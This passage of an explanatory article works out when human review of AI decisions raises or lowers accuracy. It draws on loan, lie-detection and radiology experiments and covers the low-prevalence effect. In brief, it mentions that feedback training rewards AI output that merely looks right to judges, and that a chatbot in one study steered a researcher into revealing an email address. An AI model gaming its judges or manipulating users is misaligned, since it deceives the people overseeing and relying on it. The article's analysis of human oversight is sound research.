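If DocBot's doctors behaved like this, they would correct 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of its errors and change 0.2 × 0.66, or about 13%, of its right answers to wrong ones. The hospital's accuracy would be 84.5%, better than the doctors alone but worse than DocBot alone. To match DocBot, the doctors would have to adopt right advice nearly two-thirds of the time without adopting wrong advice more often.

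In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* gives reasons why people hold on to their own answers. Reviewers want to contribute something, especially when they are responsible for the result. They also underestimate how accurate the AI is, even after seeing the statistics, and tend to trust human judgement more.

### Reviewing only the doubtful cases

The break-even condition applies to the cases the reviewer sees, so an organisation can change the result by changing which cases it sends for review. Suppose the 98% system can flag 1,000 of its 10,000 decisions as doubtful, and that these contain 150 of the 200 errors. The AI is right on only 85% of the flagged decisions, so the required ratio is 5.7, and Marta's ratio of 10 is enough.

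| | Errors repaired | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy over all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 98.0% |
| Marta reviews the 1,000 flagged cases | 75 | 42.5 | 98.3% |
| Marta reviews everything | 100 | 490 | 94.1% |

(The half case arises because these are averages.) The other 9,000 decisions contain only 50 errors. If Marta read them too, she would correct 25 more errors but make 447.5 more right answers wrong.

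Whether Marta's review helps depends on how many errors the system flags. She breaks even when about 9% of the decisions she reviews are wrong, so 1,000 flagged cases must contain at least 91 errors. If the system picked the cases at random, they would contain about 20, and her review would again lower accuracy. Nobody looks at the 50 errors outside the flagged cases. A bank that cares about average accuracy may accept this, but selective review doesn't help an applicant like Ana if the system is confidently wrong about her.

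An AI's own confidence can help identify the cases it is likely to get wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI was wrong on 76 of the 122 questions on which its confidence was low. Almost any reviewer would raise accuracy on a set with that many errors. But finding the errors did not mean that people could fix them. Showing participants the AI's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the AI had got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, a gain that was not statistically significant. Trials that route cases to different amounts of review test more directly whether such flags help.

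### When some mistakes matter more

So far we have counted every mistake equally, which is often unreasonable. Suppose an AI has cleared 10,000 scans as healthy, but 200 of them show cancer. A reviewer with Marta's rates finds 100 of the cancers and sends 490 healthy people for further tests. Accuracy falls from 98% to 94.1%, as before.

Now suppose a missed cancer does ten times as much harm as an unnecessary test. Without review, the harm is 200 × 10 = 2,000 units. With review, it is 100 × 10 for the cancers still missed, plus 490 for the unnecessary tests, or 1,490 units. The reviewer is therefore well worth having, even though review makes the decisions less accurate.

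The general condition multiplies the old threshold by the relative harm of the two mistakes:

c / h > [A / (1 − A)] × (harm from spoiling a right answer / harm from leaving an error in place)

Here the threshold falls from 49 to 4.9. The adjustment can also weaken the case for review. On the 90% system, where Marta repairs 500 errors and spoils 450 right answers, she does more harm than good if each spoiled answer is over 11% worse than each error she repairs. A system that makes two kinds of error, such as refusing good borrowers and accepting bad ones, needs a separate pair of rates for each kind.

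The condition is only as reliable as the harm ratio, which someone has to choose. An organisation that defends an inaccurate review process by arguing that the errors it catches are serious should be willing to state the ratio.

Review also takes time. If Marta spends three minutes on each of the 1,000 flagged cases, she works 50 hours for a net gain of 32.5 right decisions, or about an hour and a half for each. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) does a similar calculation for consultants on a task chosen to be beyond GPT-4's abilities. Those given GPT-4 and an overview of prompting finished 11.5 minutes sooner than those without GPT-4, but were right 60% of the time instead of 84.5%. The time saved made up for the extra errors only if avoiding a wrong answer was worth less than about 47 minutes of work, and few clients would accept that.

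### Private information and shared errors

Private information can make a reviewer more useful even if he repairs fewer errors. Suppose Tomas overrides the system only when he has private information, such as the story of Ana's roadworks. That happens in 30 of his 1,000 files, and he is right in 24 of them. He now repairs 24 errors instead of 60, but he spoils only six right answers instead of 85. The bank therefore makes 868 right decisions, compared with 850 for the AI alone and 825 under his old habits.

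Shared errors have the opposite effect. If reviewers tend to get the same cases wrong as the AI, they correct fewer of its errors. Suppose DocBot's doctors are right 80% of the time overall but only 50% of the time on the cases that DocBot gets wrong. Their correction rate then falls from 64% to 40%, even if they stand by their own right answers as often as before.

Berger and colleagues found signs of this in their ten datasets. They simulated an arrangement in which a person and the AI judge each case separately, and a second person who has not seen the AI's advice breaks any tie. The second person sided with the AI 71% of the time when the AI was right and the first person wrong, but rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time when the AI was wrong and the first person right. On questions with two options, random guessing would reject the AI's answer 50% of the time.

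The arrangement still beat ordinary advice in all ten datasets, because the AI was right 77% of the time and the tie-breakers were good at confirming its correct answers. But the result is a reason not to treat agreement between a person and an AI as strong evidence that both are right.

### Why people miss rare errors

When a system is right 99% of the time, only one in every hundred cases its reviewer checks contains an error. People are bad at finding things that rarely appear, a problem psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

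Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, studied how the rarity of cancer affects its detection in a working breast cancer clinic. Over nine months, they mixed 100 test mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists. Cancers remained rare, at about 1% of cases. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer.

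The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. They raised false alarms on 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that was not statistically significant. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers.

The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers, since the radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study. Evans and colleagues argue that knowing this should have made the radiologists less careful, because no patient was at risk. The argument is reasonable, but it does not rule out other differences, such as interruptions in the clinic.

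The effect appears in many other experiments. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices. The size of the shift is uncertain, because smaller studies reported larger effects and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

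In the signal-detection terms that Langer and colleagues apply to oversight, people raise their threshold for reporting a target when targets are rare. If they do the same when looking for rare AI mistakes, c and h should both fall. None of these studies tested that directly, since the participants were looking for tumours, weapons or shapes.

If only accuracy matters, raising the threshold is the right response to rare errors. The standard signal-detection model assumes that a reviewer's levels of suspicion about right and wrong outputs follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width. Under this assumption, Marta's rates of 50% and 5% determine how well she can tell right outputs from wrong ones, and we can use that to calculate her best threshold.

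With the 90% accurate system, she should correct about 304 errors per 10,000 cases and change 139 right answers to wrong ones, raising accuracy to 91.6%. She should correct only about 12 errors with the 98% accurate system, and introduce seven. Even with perfect judgement about when to act, she would add only five right decisions there and leave 188 of the 200 original errors in place.

This is a bad tradeoff if the errors are dangerous. At 1% prevalence, a radiologist who called every mammogram healthy would be right 99% of the time. But it is hard to make people more alert to rare targets without also causing false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier set of experiments that tried seven remedies. Only one helped people find more targets, and it also increased false alarms. It mixed in short bursts of cases where targets were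 common and told people whether they had been right.

Adding more reviewers may not help either. In one condition reported in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), 10% of cases contained a target, and individuals missed more than half of the targets. Pooling several people's judgements increased the miss rate, because the majority was usually wrong about cases that contained a target.

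### What happens when the AI improves

The comparison between Marta's two systems changed the AI but kept her rates fixed. It shows why the same reviewer behaviour can raise accuracy with one system and lower it with another, but it is not a forecast, because real reviewers adjust to the system they are reviewing.

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) had 193 people choose uncrewed vehicles for missions with advice that was right either 65% or 90% of the time. People rejected right advice less often when it came from the more reliable system, so h was lower. Their overall rate of rejecting wrong advice did not differ between the systems, although earlier studies had found that people reject less wrong advice as reliability rises.

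A fall in h helps but may not be large enough. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people rely more on automation as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the improvement warrants, so they fall further short of the best result they could achieve.

The correction rate may also fall, because a better system has usually stopped making the obvious mistakes and the ones that remain may be harder to see. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a paper on research done by AI, gives two more reasons: AI mistakes may not resemble the human mistakes reviewers know how to look for, and training on human feedback rewards output that looks right to human judges.

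How many errors a reviewer catches also depends on how many they expect. *Counting the Bandages* reports an experiment in which an AI reviewer checked drafts with a true error rate of 30%. When its instructions gave the rate as 3%, it checked less and let more errors through. A person who has heard that a system is nearly perfect might do the same.

A bank that upgrades its system therefore has to measure its reviewers again, and this gets harder as the AI gets better. A test of 1,000 ordinary cases from a 98% system contains only about 20 errors. If Marta repairs ten of them, her true correction rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. The bank could plant known errors among her files. Evans and colleagues did this with cancers, and they suggest that clinics could do it routinely. But the bank would have to plant the errors slowly, because a reviewer who starts finding errors every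 few minutes will no longer behave like one who rarely sees them.

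## Experiments with students and online participants

Researchers who use tasks with known answers often recruit students or online participants, because hundreds of them will do the same task for a small fee. Researchers can also randomly choose which participants may change the AI's recommendation, which a bank is unlikely to do with real loans.

### Adjusting a forecast

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) compared people who could adjust a recommendation with people who could not. The 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, each saw profiles of 20 American pupils and guessed each pupil's percentile in a national maths test, meaning the share of pupils who scored lower. Each profile listed nine facts, such as the pupil's favourite subject and family background.

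Before each block of five profiles, participants chose whether to get recommendations from a statistical model or from another person. They knew that both sources missed by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. Sele and Chugunova picked the recommendations so that the two sources never differed by more than two percentiles. They randomly assigned 108 participants to submit the recommendation unchanged, while the other 184 could change it. Participants earned more money for better predictions but did not find out during the experiment how well they were doing.

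Participants who could not change the algorithm's recommendation chose to use the algorithm 66% of the time. Letting participants adjust the recommendation raised this by 7 percentage points and made them more confident in their predictions. But their predictions got slightly worse, with the average error rising from 17.4 percentiles to 18.0.

That loss is small and only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), so its exact size shouldn't carry much weight. The adjustments behind it are more informative. Participants changed 63% of the recommendations, and the average change was 6.9 percentiles, counting unchanged recommendations as zero. If both groups started from equally good recommendations, about 3.2 of those percentiles were towards the truth and 3.8 were away from it. A forecast like this is never simply right or wrong, so these are the nearest equivalents to corrections and harmful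 overrides. Participants were not rubber-stamping the recommendations, but their good and bad adjustments nearly cancelled out.

Participants also intervened less when the model's error was large, which is when review would have been most useful. They changed 60% of the recommendations that were at least 26 percentiles off, compared with 64% of the others. The changes they made to the worst recommendations were also smaller, at 9.6 percentiles compared with 11.3. A likely reason is that nothing on the screen marked the bad cases. Participants had only the same nine facts as the model, so a pupil who did far better than her profile suggested was as hard for them to predict as for the model.

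One argument for human review is that an algorithm helps only if people use it, and the power to adjust its predictions made people more willing to do so. In this experiment, the extra uptake could not improve accuracy because the algorithm and the alternative were equally good. If the algorithm had been better, seven more users in every hundred could have made up for a loss of 0.6 percentiles per prediction, but only if each of them gained about 8.6 percentiles by switching, which is half the average error. Letting staff overrule a good system would be easier to justify in a workplace where they would otherwise refuse to use it.

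### Rejecting accusations of lying

Sele and Chugunova's participants had no way to tell which recommendations were unreliable. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), participants could see how confident the AI was in each judgement. The 373 online participants each judged ten written accounts of events such as an operation or a car accident, half truthful and half deceptive. Next to each account, a slider showed the judgement of an invented AI, from a confident "lie" to a confident "truth". Participants then set a slider of their own. The AI was right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% of the time for the others, and they knew which one they had.

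Loconte and colleagues scored the results by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen true account gets a more truthful rating than a randomly chosen lie, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The strong AI scored 0.90 by itself, but people who had its judgements in front of them scored only 0.76. The weak AI scored 0.54 and people using it scored 0.57, a difference that was not statistically significant. (The paper's discussion calls these figures accuracy, but they are not percentages of right answers.)

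People mainly resisted the AI when it labelled an account a lie. On a 100-point scale, they moved those judgements an average of 19 points towards "truth", and moved judgements of "truth" only 5 points the other way. The more confident the accusation, the further they moved it. Sensibly, they also moved the weak AI's accusations further than the strong AI's.

Part of the confidence effect may come from the slider, because a person who ignores the AI and always answers near the middle will be further from an extreme judgement than from a mild one. But this would apply equally to judgements of "truth", where the gap between people's answers and the AI's stayed about the same as the AI's confidence rose. So people do seem to be especially resistant to accusations.

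Loconte and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that people normally assume others are honest, and calling someone a liar has unwelcome social consequences. The second is that people overrate their own ability to detect lies. In past research, ordinary people detected lies at about the rate expected by chance, yet participants with the 89% accurate AI rated their own performance slightly above the AI's on average. Those who rated themselves more highly departed further from its judgements.

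Reluctance to accuse people can be reasonable, since a false accusation may do more harm than a missed lie, but it doesn't fully explain the result. The AUC depends only on how the accounts rank against each other, so it would not have changed if everyone had shifted every rating towards "truth" by the same amount. It fell because people also made the ranking less accurate, either by misjudging particular accounts or by differing a lot in how reluctant they were to accuse people.

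The break-even condition helps explain why people did no better with the weak AI. To improve on an AI that is right 89% of the time, a reviewer's correction rate must be about eight times the harmful override rate. For an AI that is right 54% of the time, it need only be 1.2 times as high. But a reviewer who cannot tell lies from truths will overturn right and wrong outputs at about the same rate, and so cannot be relied on to reach even that ratio. An earlier experiment by two of the same researchers, Bennett Kleinberg and Bruno Verschuere, fits this account. They let people overrule or adjust a lie-detection model that was right 69% of the time, and accuracy fell to chance.

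Participants received a flat fee however well they did, and nothing happened to anyone they called a liar. Loconte and colleagues also excluded about a quarter of the people they recruited, nearly all for failing attention checks. When they included these people, they no longer found evidence that the AI's overall accuracy changed how people responded to confident accusations.

### The AI's two best guesses

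People are unlikely to show much skill at detecting lies, but *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* also covers science, factual research and long texts. The AI, a small OpenAI model called GPT-5-mini, got 68.9% of the test questions right, while the majority answer of online participants was right on 49.9%. The participants were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even if they had known exactly when to overrule it, they would have fixed less than a third of its errors.

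The experiment then focused on 122 questions where the AI had low confidence. One group answered them unaided, and a second group first saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

| | AI was right (46 questions) | AI was wrong (76 questions) | All 122 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People unaided | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| People shown the AI's top two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |
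| AI alone | 100% | 0% | 37.7% |

If we treat the participants as reviewers whose answers replace the AI's, their correction rate was 24.6% and their harmful override rate was 39.1%. The ratio of the first to the second is 0.63, just above the 0.61 needed to break even with an AI this inaccurate, so they outperformed the AI by less than one question in 122. Unaided people would have corrected 19.3% of the AI's errors and replaced 56.5% of its right answers with wrong ones. The AI's suggestions helped mostly by reducing harmful overrides, and much less by increasing corrections.

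The paper attributes this to overreliance. Participants adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the AI was right, and still did so 61% of the time when it was wrong. This is some evidence of overreliance, but the comparison is not quite fair to the participants. When the AI's preferred answer was wrong, the right answer might not have been among the two suggestions, so even a reader with excellent judgement would have gained less from seeing them. The gains are also uncertain. They were 17.4 points where the AI was right (95% interval 5.8 to 29.0) and 5.3 points where it was wrong (95% interval −2.2 to 12.7). These intervals overlap, and the experiment does not firmly establish that the suggestions helped more when the AI was right.

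In individual cases, the suggestions helped when they gave people something specific to look for in a long text. They did harm on tedious questions, where people relied on them instead of checking. Participants also tended to fix on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right.

In one set of chat transcripts, people noticed when a chatbot was steering a researcher towards giving away an email address, which the AI missed. They overlooked suspicious links disguised as educational material, but the AI caught them. There were few such cases, but they show that a less accurate reviewer can still catch things that the AI does not.

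### Working with GPT-4o

In the lie-detection and forecasting experiments, people received a finished judgement and could only accept or change it. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, studied people who could talk to the AI and reached a much more favourable conclusion. They report that GPT-4o alone was right 71% of the time and that people working with it did better. Even Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model that scored 39% alone, raised people's accuracy by an estimated 16 percentage points.

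The data came from *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), in which online participants answered multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning. Each participant answered a few alone and then nine more with a chatbot, earning ten cents for every right answer. They could not paste the question into the chat, so they had to type out what they wanted to know.

Whether people beat GPT-4o depends on how one tests GPT-4o. Chang and colleagues tested each model in two main ways. One made it reply with a single letter, which is how many standard benchmarks work. The other let it write out an answer, as it would for a user. Weighting their results by the number of questions in each subject gives these averages:

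| | Person alone | AI alone, one letter | AI alone, written answer | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 71% | 87% | 78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 39% | 64% | 69–73% |

The single-letter scores match the ones Riedl and Weidmann use for the AI alone. A model that must answer a maths problem with one letter cannot write out its working, and no sensible organisation would use it that way. When GPT-4o could write out its answer, it scored about nine points higher than people who had its help. It beat them on four of the five sets of questions, and the difference on the fifth, moral reasoning, was not significant. The results are therefore good evidence of augmentation, but poor evidence that a person with GPT-4o does better than GPT-4o alone.

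The same problem affects Riedl and Weidmann's finding that people improved even on questions the AI could not solve alone. They used the single-letter test to identify those questions, and GPT-4o could probably solve many of them if it could show its working.

The result for Llama is more robust. People with Llama were right more often than either people or Llama alone, even when Llama could write freely. Some of this gain comes from averaging over subject areas, since people were much better than Llama at moral reasoning and Llama was better at physics.

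Many of the mistakes people made with GPT-4o came after it had failed to give them the right answer, so these were not harmful overrides. Chang and colleagues looked at over 300 conversations that ended in a wrong answer to a question GPT-4o had always answered correctly by itself. GPT-4o had given the user the right answer in only 36% of them. In the rest it gave a wrong answer or no clear one, often because the user had asked a slightly different question or left out a number. A loan officer who has to question a chatbot can make this kind of mistake, unlike one who receives a finished recommendation.

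Chang and colleagues also report that the chatbots' help fixed 54% of people's wrong answers and spoiled 10% of their right ones. These rates start from the person's first answer, whereas correction and harmful override rates start from the AI's. They show that the AI was a good reviewer of people, but they don't measure how well people review AI.

### What skilled users did

To explain why some people benefited much more from the chatbots than others, Riedl and Weidmann estimated separately how well each of 667 people did alone and with AI. The two abilities were only moderately correlated (0.34), so the people who did best alone were not always the best with a chatbot. This explanation does not depend on how they tested the AI alone.

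Those who did well with AI tended to write as if they were considering what information the chatbot had and what it still needed. They filled in missing context, explained how much they understood, asked for reasons, and questioned answers that looked wrong. Riedl and Weidmann had a language model score each person's messages from 0 to 5 for signs of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others know and intend. Higher scores went with better results when people used AI, but not reliably when they worked alone. The same person also tended to get better responses on questions where their score was higher than usual.

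The main score gave credit for pleasantries such as "thanks", but a narrower score that excluded them produced the same pattern. The link is fairly weak. Riedl and Weidmann accept that they cannot show that thinking about the chatbot's knowledge caused the better results, since the study only observed what people did. People who write clear requests may just get clear replies. An experiment that taught some users to write this way would give stronger evidence about the cause.

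Their second dataset, from a 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, is closer to ordinary review of AI decisions. In the experiment, 1,621 people judged whether book and beer reviews were positive or answered questions from a law school entrance test. Most of them saw an AI's answer, its confidence and sometimes an explanation, but could not ask it anything. Riedl and Weidmann stress that on all 23 questions the AI got wrong, people who saw its answer did worse than people working alone.

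That comparison shows the harm done by bad advice. For someone deciding whether to add a reviewer, the comparison with the AI alone matters more, and there these participants did well. Riedl and Weidmann's figures imply the following rates:

| Task | AI accuracy | Correction rate | Harmful override rate | Ratio | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 84% | 70% | 5% | 15 | 5.3 |
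| Beer reviews | 84% | 73% | 8% | 9 | 5.3 |
| Law school questions | 65% | 44% | 17% | 2.6 | 1.9 |

So ordinary people can improve on an AI's output, even when they can only accept or reject it. It probably helped that they could do these tasks themselves. Working alone, they were right on 88% of the book reviews and 82% of the beer reviews, about as often as the AI. However, the correction rates are based on only seven or eight AI errors per task. When Riedl and Weidmann allowed for this, the advantage over both the AI and unaided people still held for the book and beer reviews, but no longer for the law school questions.

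GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B date from 2024, and the classifiers are older. Newer models make far fewer mistakes on questions like these, so reviewers would find it harder to improve on their answers.

### What carries over to professionals

These experiments are a good test of whether the power to change an AI's output is enough to improve it. The forecasting and lie-detection results show that it is not, even when people are trying and know how reliable the system is. An organisation that wants to rely on its reviewers should therefore be able to say what advantage they have over these participants.

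The most obvious candidate is private information. Participants had no information that the AI lacked about the pupils or car accidents, unlike Tomas, who knew about the roadworks outside Ana's bakery. The experiments therefore cannot show how often professionals have such knowledge or how well they use it.

Expertise is another, but its effect is harder to predict. An experienced teacher might have adjusted the maths forecasts better, but Sele and Chugunova point out that experts might also have followed the recommendations less closely than their participants did, which could have made the results worse. In some fields experience adds little. Loconte and colleagues cite research finding that police officers are not much better than anyone else at detecting lies.

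The lack of feedback in these experiments is realistic for some jobs. A loan officer, for example, doesn't find out whether the applicants he turned down would have repaid. But a doctor may eventually see the biopsy result, and could learn over the years which of the AI's recommendations to distrust.

Low stakes could distort the results in either direction. Someone who might have to justify a decision to an ombudsman could read the file more carefully than someone earning ten cents an answer, or could follow the computer because that is easier to defend. None of these participants had to justify their decisions to anyone, so we can't tell from their results which is more likely.

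In other ways, the experiments probably overstated how well reviewers perform at work. Sessions were short, usually under an hour, and the AI made mistakes often enough to keep people alert. Even the strong lie detector was wrong on about one account in nine, while a professional may work for months with a system that is wrong once in a hundred cases. Researchers also routinely discard the answers of people who fail attention checks, but a bank's decisions include those made by officers who have stopped paying attention.

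## Experiments with doctors

Doctors often have expertise and private information that online participants lack. An experiment with radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, measured the value of private information separately from the value of AI advice.

### Radiologists and a chest X-ray model

For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. (The paper first appeared in 2023, and the figures here come from its August 2026 version.) The radiologists diagnosed past patients of Stanford's hospitals. They always saw the patient's chest X-ray, and random assignment determined whether they also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither.

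The AI was CheXpert, a model trained on 224,316 chest X-rays, which gave a probability for each possible finding. It had no access to the patient's clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), which can change what an image means. For example, a cloudy patch on a lung could be fluid, pus or blood. In a patient with a persistent cough, it is probably pus from pneumonia, but without the cough, cancer becomes more likely.

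For each finding, the radiologists used a slider to rate how likely it was, and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers cloudy patches in the lungs and abnormalities around the heart. Most such conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues scored everyone against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Yet showing them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, even though their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error, but only by 4%. This is one of the few direct measurements of how much private information helps a reviewer.

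The AI's average effect was close to zero because gains on some cases offset losses on others. Confident predictions that a finding was absent made the radiologists more accurate, while uncertain predictions made them less accurate. The predictions also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but reduced the accuracy of those who had been confident that nothing was there. Paying some of the radiologists a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

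The AI's lead over the radiologists depends on whose opinion counts as correct. When Agarwal and colleagues judged everyone against the consensus of the participating radiologists instead of the five specialists, the AI scored slightly below the middle of the group. Under every standard they tried, however, AI advice did not help the radiologists on average.

### Counting the same evidence twice

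More information cannot, on average, hurt someone who uses it correctly, because she can ignore a worthless prediction. If the AI's predictions made radiologists less accurate in some cases, the radiologists must have been combining those predictions with their own readings incorrectly. Agarwal and colleagues built a model to find out how.

The model compares the radiologists with a Bayesian, someone who revises probabilities exactly as probability theory requires. It uses odds, so a 20% chance of disease is odds of 1 to 4. A Bayesian starts with the odds from her own reading. She then multiplies them by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the AI's prediction would be if the disease were present than if it were absent. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition and lets us give each source a weight:

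log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log(odds from her own reading)

For a Bayesian, both weights are 1. A radiologist shows automation neglect if b is smaller than d, and automation bias if b is larger.

The second kind of mistake is in the likelihood ratio. A Bayesian asks how likely the AI's prediction would be given what she has already seen in the X-ray. Someone who treats the prediction as independent evidence leaves out that condition, which Agarwal and colleagues call signal dependence neglect. The mistake is easy to make here because the radiologist and the AI use the same image.

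Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 patients have pneumonia. Of those 100, 80 have a faint shadow on their X-rays, and 180 of the 900 patients without pneumonia also have one. A radiologist, Leila, sees the shadow on a patient's X-ray. Of the 260 patients with a shadow, 80 have pneumonia, so she correctly puts this patient's chance of pneumonia at 31%.

Suppose the AI responds only to the shadow, so that it also reports 31%. Leila has learned nothing new and should stay at 31%. If she treats the AI's report as separate evidence, she counts the shadow twice. Because the shadow is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without, she multiplies her odds by four a second time, from 80:180 to 320:180, and arrives at 64%.

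Leila can even revise her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose a better AI accounts for the shadow and for details she missed, and reports a 20% chance of pneumonia. If she has no further information, she should lower her estimate from 31% to 20%. But if she treats the prediction as independent evidence, she will raise her estimate, because 20% is double the 10% of patients who have pneumonia in the first place. Her odds go up by a factor of 2.25, and she ends at 50%.

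The radiologists behaved much like this. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, seeing it raised their estimates on average, whereas a Bayesian's estimates would have fallen. In the version of the model that best fitted the data, the radiologists ignored the overlap and also gave the AI too little weight (b = 0.26, d = 0.88).

The low weight reduces the double counting but doesn't reverse it. In the last example, Leila would go from 31% to 35% with a weight of 0.26 on the AI and full weight on her own reading. Even that small a change could affect her decision, because the typical radiologist in the experiment acted as if a missed finding was twice as bad as a false alarm. At that ratio, follow-up is worthwhile once the chance of disease passes 33%.

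Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the radiologists' readings by what the theory predicts for someone who ignores the overlap. Errors here can range from 0 to 100 points.

| Effect of treating the AI as independent evidence | Share of readings | Change in average error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the estimate the right way, no further than it should go | 25% | 9.5 points lower |
| Moves it the right way, but overstates the evidence | 52% | 3.2 points higher |
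| Moves it the wrong way | 23% | 4.2 points higher |

These changes almost exactly cancel when weighted by their shares, which is why the overall effect was flat. Agarwal and colleagues did not include the estimation method in their preregistered plan, so the precise weights deserve some caution. Still, the main rival explanations fit less well. For example, fear of liability might make radiologists reluctant to rule anything out, but they did lower their estimates when the AI predicted with high confidence that a finding was absent.

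### Why underweighting alone does no harm

Automation neglect, or giving the AI's prediction too little weight, can by itself only waste some of the benefit of AI assistance. Suppose Leila starts at 25%, below her 33% threshold for follow-up, and the AI's prediction ought to take her to 60%. If she stops at 40%, she still orders the follow-up, as she should. If she stops at 30%, she does not order it, but she wouldn't have done so without the AI either.

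In general, someone who only underweights the AI moves her estimate in the right direction, but not far enough. If that partial move takes her across the decision threshold, the full move would have too. A Bayesian with the same information would therefore also have changed every decision she changes.

This protection does not extend to automation bias or to ignoring the overlap between the AI's information and the radiologist's own. A radiologist who gives the AI too much weight can cross a decision threshold that she should have stayed below, and one who ignores the overlap can move her assessment in the wrong direction. The harm that the AI did when its predictions were uncertain is therefore evidence of something besides neglect. However, the proof assumes that radiologists give their own reading full weight, and the estimated weight is 0.88, slightly below 1.

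A hospital could address radiologists' neglect of the AI's predictions by telling them to trust the AI more. But if they still treated those predictions as independent of what they had seen themselves, they would also count the shared evidence more heavily. They would need to learn what the AI's prediction adds to what they have already seen, which is much harder to teach.

### Dividing the cases instead of sharing them

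Agarwal and colleagues then asked who should decide each case: the AI, a radiologist without AI, or a radiologist with it. When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, its predictions made radiologists more accurate, but the AI alone was even more accurate. When the AI was unsure, radiologists did better without seeing its prediction. A radiologist with AI is therefore the best choice in few cases. Radiologists also took about 4% longer when they used the AI.

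For cloudy patches, the AI would decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis cost less than about $100, because a radiologist costs about $10 per patient. If a missed diagnosis were extremely costly, radiologists would decide about half of the cases, mostly without AI. If radiologists had combined the information correctly, many more cases would have gone to a radiologist with AI.

The plan resembles sending only doubtful decisions to a reviewer, but it also hides the AI's output from that reviewer. The evidence for it comes from an experiment in which radiologists saw a mixture of cases. If a hospital sent them only the cases the AI was uncertain about, they would know it and might read them differently. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that training might correct the mistakes. No radiologist would see half of the cases, so the hospital would have to answer for those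 as an institution.

### Doctors with language models

CheXpert, from 2019, produces only probabilities, whereas language models can discuss a whole case. The first well-known trial of doctors using a language model had a similar result. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six vignettes, which are short written descriptions of patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and the other half had only the usual sources.

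Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps. The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The physicians had no training in GPT-4 and could use it however they liked. When the researchers tested GPT-4 alone, they used a prompt they had refined and gave it the full vignette. Some of the gap may therefore reflect differences in prompting skill. Chang and colleagues found the same problem among online participants, whose questions often failed to elicit answers that GPT-4o could give. The score for GPT-4 alone also came from just three runs on six cases, and GPT-4's advantage over the physicians working without it could plausibly have been anywhere from 2 to 30 points.

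Doctors working with AI have done better in later trials. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review, describes a trial in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points, though they took about two minutes longer per case. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians diagnosed more accurately with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own. But according to *AI Consilium* (2026), neither trial showed that physicians with AI did better than the AI alone. In the terms used earlier, there is now decent evidence of augmentation among doctors but little evidence of synergy.

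*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) helps explain why. With a language model, 46 physicians improved their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. They adopted the model's answer 64% of the time when it was right and they had been wrong, but they also gave up their own right answer 35% of the time when the model was wrong. They were more likely than the people in Berger and colleagues' ten datasets to follow advice, whether it was right or wrong.

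We can use these rates to estimate how accurate a model has to be before such physicians make its answers worse. If their mistakes were independent of the model's, they would correct 0.708 × 0.646, or about 46%, of its errors and spoil 0.292 × 0.357, or about 10%, of its right answers. The first rate is 4.4 times the second, so the physicians would improve the answers of a model that is right less than about 81% of the time. This threshold would be different if doctors and models tend to find the same cases hard.

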